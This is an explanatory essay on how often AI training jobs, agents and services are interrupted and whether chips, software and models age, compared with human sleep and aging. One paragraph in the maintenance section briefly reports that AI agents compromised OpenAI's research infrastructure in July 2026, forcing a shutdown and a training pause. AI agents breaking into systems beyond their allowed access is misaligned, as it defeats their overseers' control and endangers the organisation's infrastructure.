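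Meta addressed this by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts. The other groups keep training, and the recovering group copies the latest state from them. This reduced the delay from each failure to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. The amount of data in each training step varies because a group is sometimes missing, but tests on 256 chips showed no significant effect on the quality of the finished model.

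### Chips that give wrong answers

A chip can also produce a wrong result and keep running without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This can do more damage than a crash because the chips combine their results at every step, so one wrong number can spread to all of them.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate from Google's data centers that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better. The median faulty AI chip gave a wrong result about once per 1,100 hours of operation that the researchers checked.

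By these figures, a cluster of 16,384 unscreened chips would contain about 16 faulty ones and produce a wrong result roughly every three days. That would be about 19 wrong results in 54 days, but Meta attributed only six interruptions to Llama 3's training to silent corruption. Its engineers may have already removed some faulty chips, and some wrong results may have done no noticeable harm. Google has estimated that training its Gemini models involved one silent corruption event every week or two, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

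Finding the chip responsible for an error can be slow. In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to only seven servers, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and tested it.

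Testing before use misses most faulty chips. For one type of server, Google found only 12% of the defective machines in the last round of tests before putting them into use. Routine tests later found 29%, investigations of crashes and other suspicious events 49%, and checks built into users' software 10%. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught 70% of cases. Meta and ByteDance also run small training jobs that should give identical results every time, and look for any server whose results differ. This can still miss a chip that only goes wrong occasionally.

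Researchers are also trying to catch errors during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) deliberately corrupted the calculations of two small language models to test a detector that flags suspicious steps to be repeated. The detector caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other. It caught just over 40% of faults that changed only ten numbers, though such small faults may also matter less.

The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. At 20 seconds a step, as in Meta's largest jobs, that would be two or three false alarms a day, far more than Google's estimate of real events. But each would require repeating only one step, adding about a minute of training a day in total. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also found that repeating the latest step was an effective remedy, in experiments on a single chip.

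### Moving an agent to another machine

Hardware failures matter less to an agent in use than to a training job, because other machines already have the model's weights and the software saves the agent's transcript as it works. If a chip fails while the agent is writing a sentence, another machine can read the transcript and continue, and the agent loses at most a few minutes.

The agent also depends on far fewer chips than a large training run does. A copy of a model that runs on eight chips would fail about every 260 days at the rate seen in Llama 3's training. Companies spread some very large models over hundreds of chips. A copy on 320 chips would fail about once a week, but other copies could take over its work while it was down.

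The transcript doesn't contain everything, however, such as a program the agent has running on another computer or a half-filled form open in a browser. If a crash destroys these, the transcript still shows the new machine what the agent was doing, but the agent may have to start that step again. The transcript also may not show whether the last action went through. The agent can safely rerun a calculation, but repeating a payment could mean paying an invoice twice.

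### How often AI services are down

An agent is available only if the whole service is working, including its network and login system. Anthropic (2026) published the availability of its services over the 90 days to 26 August 2026 on its status page, and Notebookcheck collected OpenAI's own figures for another 90-day period. The hours are calculated from the percentages.

| Service | Availability | Hours lost in 90 days | Hours lost in a year at that rate |
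|---|---|---|---|
| Claude website and app | 99.36% | 13.8 | 56 |
| Claude Code | 99.38% | 13.4 | 54 |
| Claude API | 99.46% | 11.7 | 47 |
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 | 32 |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 | 5 |

An API is the connection that other companies' programs use to access the models. The figures are averages across different kinds of customer, so some customers will have had more downtime and others less.

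The Claude API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which amounts to about 20 hours of downtime, according to the Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). The institute considers this substandard for business software.

ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that days with major disruption across four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the increase probably reflects Claude's growing number of users. A day counted as a major disruption if users reported more than ten times as many problems as on that service's median day, and Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which would have kept its median low.

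Even at 99% availability, an AI service is down for about 88 hours a year, while a person who sleeps eight hours a night is asleep for 2,920 hours, about 33 times as long.

This comparison makes the service look better than it should in one respect, because an outage can stop every copy of a model at once. People sleep at different times and can arrange shifts, so a hospital always has somebody awake. A company with 1,000 agents on a single service at 99% availability would have none of them working for about 88 hours a year, and it couldn't choose which hours. If heavy demand causes the outages, they will tend to come when customers most need the service.

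Using two companies' services would reduce downtime. If the Claude and OpenAI APIs failed independently at the rates in the table, they would be down together for less than two minutes a year. But the failures may not be independent, because an outage at one company could send its users to the other and overload it. The second company's model might also handle the job differently, even with the same transcript.

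### Maintenance, power and deliberate shutdowns

Operators also interrupt working machines on purpose. During the 54 days of Llama 3's training, they made 47 planned interruptions to update the chips' built-in software or change the job, in addition to the 419 unexpected interruptions. ByteDance avoids some planned stops by delaying non-urgent changes until the next failure, since large jobs fail often. When a change can't wait, its system can restart a job on 16,384 chips in 65 seconds by leaving the existing setup in place, compared with 768 seconds for a full restart.

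A problem in a shared component can stop an entire cluster. The Delta cluster had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years. Network problems caused three, the file system caused two, maintenance caused two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one, while GPU errors caused none.

AI training can strain the power supply. If tens of thousands of chips pause together to save a checkpoint, a data center's power consumption can change by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Heat can also affect training speed, which varied by 1–2% with the time of day for Llama 3 because the chips ran slower at midday. Air conditioning can remove this daily variation.

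Security problems have caused much longer stops. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service that it used for training. It later restored the service with extra restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted 336 hours, almost four times the yearly downtime of a service with 99% availability. It affected models in training, so customers could keep using those already released.

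Governments can also take deployed models out of service. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal lasted 19 days, or 456 hours, which is about as long as a person sleeps in eight weeks.

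The withdrawal fell within the 90 days for which Anthropic reported 99.36% availability, so that figure evidently measures whether the service was working, not whether customers could use a particular model. An agent running on one of the two withdrawn models could continue from its transcript on an older model, but it might not have done the job as well because the weights were different.

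## Whether chips, software and models age

The two models that Anthropic withdrew for 19 days in 2026 could return exactly as they had been, because stored weights do not change over time. The chips and programs that run the weights do change, and so does the world in which the model is used. Whether an AI system ages therefore depends on which part is considered and on what counts as aging in people.

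### How people age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of dying grows by about the same proportion with every year of age. If *m*(*t*) is the hazard rate at age *t*, then

*m*(*t*) = *α*e^(*βt*)

For US men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* estimates *α* at 0.000058 and *β* at 0.085 a year. The risk of death doubles every ln(2)/*β* years, or about 8.2 years. It is 0.17% a year at age 40 and 5.2% at age 80, 30 times as high. A man whose risk stayed at its age-40 level would live another 575 years on average. After about age 80, reported death rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, though *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes at least part of the slowdown to bad data.

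Mental abilities decline at different ages and rates. Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, such as speed, memory and abstract reasoning, from crystallized ones, which *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* defines as knowledge and skills that people acquire from their surroundings, including expertise in a particular field. According to *Network Segregation and Integration Changes in Healthy Aging*, many studies find that fluid abilities decline continuously from about age 20, while crystallized abilities peak at around 60. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* adds that speed declines at a nearly constant rate, while working memory and reasoning decline faster as people age. Many of these studies compare people of different ages at one time, so some of the apparent decline could reflect better schooling in younger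 generations.

People therefore tend to retire not long after their knowledge has peaked. A surgeon who starts training at 18, finishes at 32 and retires at 65 spends 14 years learning for 33 years of independent work. Books and teaching pass on some of what the surgeon knew, but the next surgeon still needs 14 years of training. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom treats the ability to copy knowledge as a separate advantage of digital minds, which he calls duplicability. He says a copied program has everything the original knew from the start, whereas children are born without any of what their parents learned.

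### How chips wear out

The metal wires in a chip are so thin that the electrons flowing through them gradually push metal atoms along, a process called electromigration. The atoms leave gaps behind, and where they pile up they can touch a neighboring wire. As a gap grows, the same current flows through less metal, which moves the atoms faster, and eventually the wire breaks.

In the 1960s James Black, an engineer at Motorola, worked out an equation for the average time *t* until a wire fails:

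*t* = *A* × *j*^(−*n*) × e^(*E*/(*kT*))

*j* is the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area, *n* is usually between 1 and 2, and *A* depends on the wire's material and shape. *E* is the energy an atom needs to break loose from its neighbors, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero.

Temperature has a large effect because it is in the exponent. Atoms in a warm wire vibrate, and now and then one vibrates hard enough to break loose. If *E* is 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, a wire at 90 °C wears out about 13 times as fast as the same wire at 60 °C. If *n* is 2, doubling the current at the same temperature cuts the wire's life to a quarter. A chip that runs all night therefore wears faster than one that sits idle, but running continuously avoids the repeated heating and cooling that can crack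 solder joints.

Transistors also wear. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Over months of voltage and heat, charge gets stuck in the thin insulating layer under the gate, which shifts the threshold and makes the transistor switch more slowly. Engineers allow for this drift by running a new chip a little slower than it could go, but if the drift uses up that margin, the chip starts making mistakes. In common models the shift grows with roughly the sixth root of time, so it is only about a third larger after six years than after one.

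Some of the trapped charge escapes when the voltage is off, and the threshold partly recovers. Rest reverses this part of the drift, so microprocessors undergo very slight fatigue in the strict sense, as well as aging.

In a large batch of chips, the hazard rate falls at first as those with manufacturing faults fail, then stays low and roughly steady for years before wear makes it rise. Engineers call this the bathtub curve. Human mortality follows a similar curve, according to *On the Mortality of Companies*, with the death rate falling until about age 10 and rising later.

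The rise in failure rates with age matters in practice only if operators keep AI chips long enough to reach it. The record of interruptions during Llama 3's training covers just 54 days, so it can't show how chips fare in their fifth year. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, has a much longer record. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that reliability depended heavily on how well the cooling system removed heat. Engineers had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assemblies twice and their circuit boards once, so the parts around a chip may fail before the silicon does. But Titan's GPUs dated from about 2012, and today's AI chips use far more power, so these findings may not apply to them.

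### The dispute over depreciation

In 2025 investors began arguing about how long AI chips last because of how companies account for them. A company spreads a chip's price over the years it expects to use it. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three, so assuming a longer life makes profits look higher at first.

Many technology companies lengthened the assumed lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own again. That November, Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called lengthening these estimates a common form of fraud. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Burry thinks they replace the hardware every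 two to three years. Nvidia answered that its customers assume four to six years because they have seen the chips last that long. The research firm Alpine Macro also considered the fears overstated.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported on an analyst named Brightman, whose case is similar to Burry's. Brightman argues that AI hardware becomes obsolete in much less than the five or six years that companies assume. Fortune defines hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and its purchase price spread over its life.

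A chip can fail this test and still be worth running. If the $30,000 chip brings in $4,000 a year and costs $1,500 a year to run, the remaining $2,500 does not cover its $5,000 of yearly depreciation, so it was a bad investment. But the owner has already spent the $30,000, and switching the chip off would give up that $2,500 a year. The main exception is a data center that is short of power or space, where the owner may have to replace an old chip with a better one even though the old one still earns money.

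There is some evidence that old chips stay in use. The chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in late 2025 that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were fully booked, according to LongPort's *Is the trillion-dollar AI investment return exaggerated?*. CoreWeave has an interest in saying this because it depreciates its chips over six years, and the remark doesn't show how many A100s had failed or how far rents had fallen. SiliconANGLE argues that owners can extend a chip's life two to three times by moving it to lighter work as newer chips arrive. Both sides are mostly arguing about how soon better chips make old ones unprofitable, which is separate from wear.

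A chip that runs continuously for six years operates for 52,560 hours. A person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 29 years to work that many.

### Programs that need restarting

A program can perform worse the longer it runs, even on perfect hardware. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, in *Software Rejuvenation*, call this software aging and attribute it mainly to programs using up the computer's resources, corrupted data, and small numerical errors that add up. The most familiar case is a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing all of it. Eventually the memory runs out, and the program slows down or crashes. Bottleneck Labs' agent lost three hours because the web browser had used up its machine's memory in much this way.

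Operators deal with software aging by restarting the program before it fails. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) defines this practice as stopping an application gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean state, ideally when few people are using it. The paper describes its use at AT&T, including in a system that collected billing data. Apache, a widely used web server, similarly replaces its processes after a set number of requests.

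Planned restarts help only if the hazard rate rises. Suppose a server's hazard starts at zero after a restart and rises steadily, so that without planned restarts it crashes after 27 days on average. A crash causes an hour of downtime and a planned restart causes a minute. Without planned restarts, the server loses about 2.2 minutes a day to crashes. With a restart every four days, it loses about half a minute a day, split almost evenly between restarts and the remaining crashes. If the hazard were constant, a freshly restarted server would be as likely to crash as an old one, and each planned restart would add a minute of downtime without preventing any crashes.

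The best-known failure of this kind occurred on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US government's investigation, traced the failure to the system's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using numbers of only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so each tick introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second.

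The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks.

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift in where the radar looked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 meters |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 meters |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 meters |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 meters |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 meters |

After about 20 hours, the radar would search the wrong place and lose the target. Turning the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so restarting every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day.

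The Army had learned two weeks earlier from Israeli data that the radar's aim shifted after eight hours of operation. Its officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries that long, because the designers had expected a Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The calculation error was harmless over the few hours the designers expected, but became fatal when the battery ran continuously.

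Some programs fail only after running for a certain length of time. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to shut off the power on every Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days. According to its directive in the Federal Register (2015), a counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit would then go into a protective shutdown. The counter probably added one every hundredth of a second, since such a counter passes 2³¹, a common limit, after 248.6 days.

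The airplane had four main units so that it could survive the loss of one. But if a crew had powered them all up together, they would all have shut down together, possibly in flight. Boeing found the problem in laboratory tests before any airplane lost power this way, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the restart rule with new software. Copies of an AI system that start together with the same bug may also fail together.

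### Leaks in AI serving systems

AI models run inside such programs too. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, 2026) tested whether these programs age by running the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in six setups for 36 hours each. The setups differed in the serving software, which receives requests, passes them to the model and returns its answers. The researchers sent each setup steady traffic and recorded 34 measurements, including memory use, temperature and response time.

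All six setups leaked memory, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. The cause is probably the software around the model, because all six ran the same weights and a leak in the model's own calculation should have been about the same size in each. GPU memory use did not grow significantly.

Users would have noticed nothing, because response times and error rates hardly changed. The largest trend was a slowdown of about 2% in one setup. At 157 kilobytes an hour, a leak would take about nine months to fill one gigabyte of memory, and a server for AI models usually has hundreds. But each setup ran only once, and 36 hours is too short to catch a problem like the Boeing counter. Memory use in the worst setup also grew in sudden jumps of several megabytes, so its growth over months is hard to predict.

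In one of the programs, memory leaked about three times as fast under light traffic as under heavy traffic. This suggests that the leak depends on elapsed time rather than work done, so letting the program idle would not help. But a restart would free the memory in seconds. Software aging therefore does not exactly match either aging or fatigue, since it builds up with running time as aging does, but an operator can undo it more completely than sleep undoes fatigue.

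Programs written by AI models also age. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (Santos, Andrade and Natella, 2025) tested four AI-written applications under long workloads and found that memory use grew in all of them. Human-written programs leak memory too, so this is not evidence that AI-written ones are worse. But an agent that runs its own programs for weeks would need to restart them, even if the agent's own performance did not decline.

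### The device and the pattern

A model's weights are a list of numbers that a computer can copy without error. It can check the copy by computing a short digest of each version, such as an MD5 hash, and comparing the two. If a disk corrupts one copy, the operator can replace it with another.

Copying makes a model's weights far more durable than the disks that store them. Suppose a company keeps three copies on separate disks, each with an independent 5% chance of failing in any year, and replaces failed disks every January. It loses the weights only if all three disks fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 8,000. The weights therefore have an even chance of lasting 5,500 years, far longer than any disk would. The yearly risk of losing them also stays constant, because they are on three working disks again each January.

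The calculation assumes that disks fail independently and that somebody keeps replacing them. Every copy can disappear in a day if the company holding them goes bankrupt or deletes the model. Someone also has to keep the old software working on new chips, which may round numbers differently, so the same weights may give slightly different answers.

Bostrom's statement that microprocessors escape permanent decay is false for the chips themselves. They wear out, and their owners usually discard them within years, sooner than a brain starts to fail. The statement is true for a pattern of information that people keep copying to new chips, which is probably what he meant. A human mind is arguably such a pattern too, but nobody can move it to another brain when the first one fails. The ability to move to new chips, the basis of Hinton's argument, therefore matters more than how long any one chip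 lasts.

### Models that go out of date

A model with frozen weights contains only information from its training data. Lazaridou and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, tested language models on text written after their training data ended and found that their predictions got steadily worse the newer the text was. Making the models larger did not solve this. A model may also be out of date when it is released. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that models' knowledge of some sources stopped well before the official cutoff, partly because recent collections of web pages include many old pages.

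If 5% of the facts that matter for a job change every year, about 10% of a model's useful facts will be out of date after two years and 87% after forty. Agents can look up current facts, which adds them to the context window without changing the weights. This works well for a new tax rate but less well when a whole field has changed, because the model would have to read a textbook's worth of material at the start of every session.

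Developers have so far retired models long before this became the main problem. The table gives the service lives of four models that were among their companies' best when they came out, based on the companies' release and retirement announcements.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | January 2024 | 43 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, in ChatGPT) | March 2023 | April 2025 | 25 months |
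| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 months |

Even GPT-3 was in use for less than a tenth of the length of a 40-year career. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4 remained available to programmers after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. But none of these models had declined. GPT-4 would presumably have scored as well on a fixed test on its last day in ChatGPT as on its first. OpenAI withdrew it because a newer model performed better, and the chips that ran the old model could run the new one.

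When a model is retired, a company that has adapted its instructions and software to it has to test everything again with the next one. If that happens every two years, the company does it 20 times over a 40-year human career. Less is lost than when a surgeon retires, however, because the new model can use any notes the old one left and is usually more capable from the start. A developer can also, in principle, bring back a retired model if it has kept the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with few exceptions.

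### Hanson's aging emulations

Models with frozen weights do not learn, so they avoid one possible cause of aging. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that uploads, which he calls ems, would still grow old because they keep learning. He writes that brains, like other complex systems that adapt, "become inflexible with experience adapting to particular environments". Within a few subjective centuries, an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he puts the figure at perhaps one subjective century. A typical em in his scenario runs at 1,000 times human speed, so a one-century career would last about five weeks of calendar time.

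In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson hypothesizes that systems which adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He thinks this holds for software and product designs as well as for brains, species and single cells.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputes this hypothesis. He points out that it would apply to any advanced intelligence, and offers old software as counterexamples. Programmers have patched the Apache web server for decades. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux for one kind of personal computer, and it now runs phones and much of the internet. Lemire says both have become more flexible with age.

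Hanson replies by distinguishing a system's content, which people can add or change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which is everything else. Linux could grow for decades because its architecture suited a stable problem. He says that when a new problem needs a different architecture, a large system is so hard to change that people mostly start again. According to *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he still held this view.

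This reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, because people can always say afterward that an old system that thrived had an architecture suited to the problem, and that one they replaced had rotted. A fair test would require identifying the architecture in advance and predicting which changes will fail. The reply also weakens the case for a fixed retirement age. An em lawyer who learns new statutes is adding content, and might keep working for a very long time if the nature of legal work stayed the same.

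Evidence from human aging is ambiguous, because old people have both more experience and older brains. Fluid abilities decline with age, but so does the volume of gray matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's neurons. If the shrinkage explains the decline, an em could avoid it, since its designers could leave the shrinkage out. *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* (Ramscar et al., 2014) argues that older people are slower on many tests partly because they know more and have more to search through. An em would have that problem too. Hanson's figure is a guess, because no one has been able to study a healthy 200-year-old brain.

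Artificial networks provide a cleaner test because they have no tissue to decay. Networks that Dohare and colleagues trained on thousands of tasks lost the ability to learn, which supports Hanson's view that the problem is not specifically biological. But resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented this loss, so it was not inevitable. Hanson assumes that nobody will understand ems well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks, and his conclusion depends on this assumption at least as much as on the general hypothesis. If those tweaks included resetting a few neurons, ems might stay flexible indefinitely.

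An em's owner could also use Shulman's remedy and start each day with a copy saved at the em's peak. The copy would never become inflexible, but it would go out of date as a frozen model does, and would have to catch up every morning. If catching up on each missed year took ten minutes of reading, then after 50 years it would take more than eight hours, a full working day.
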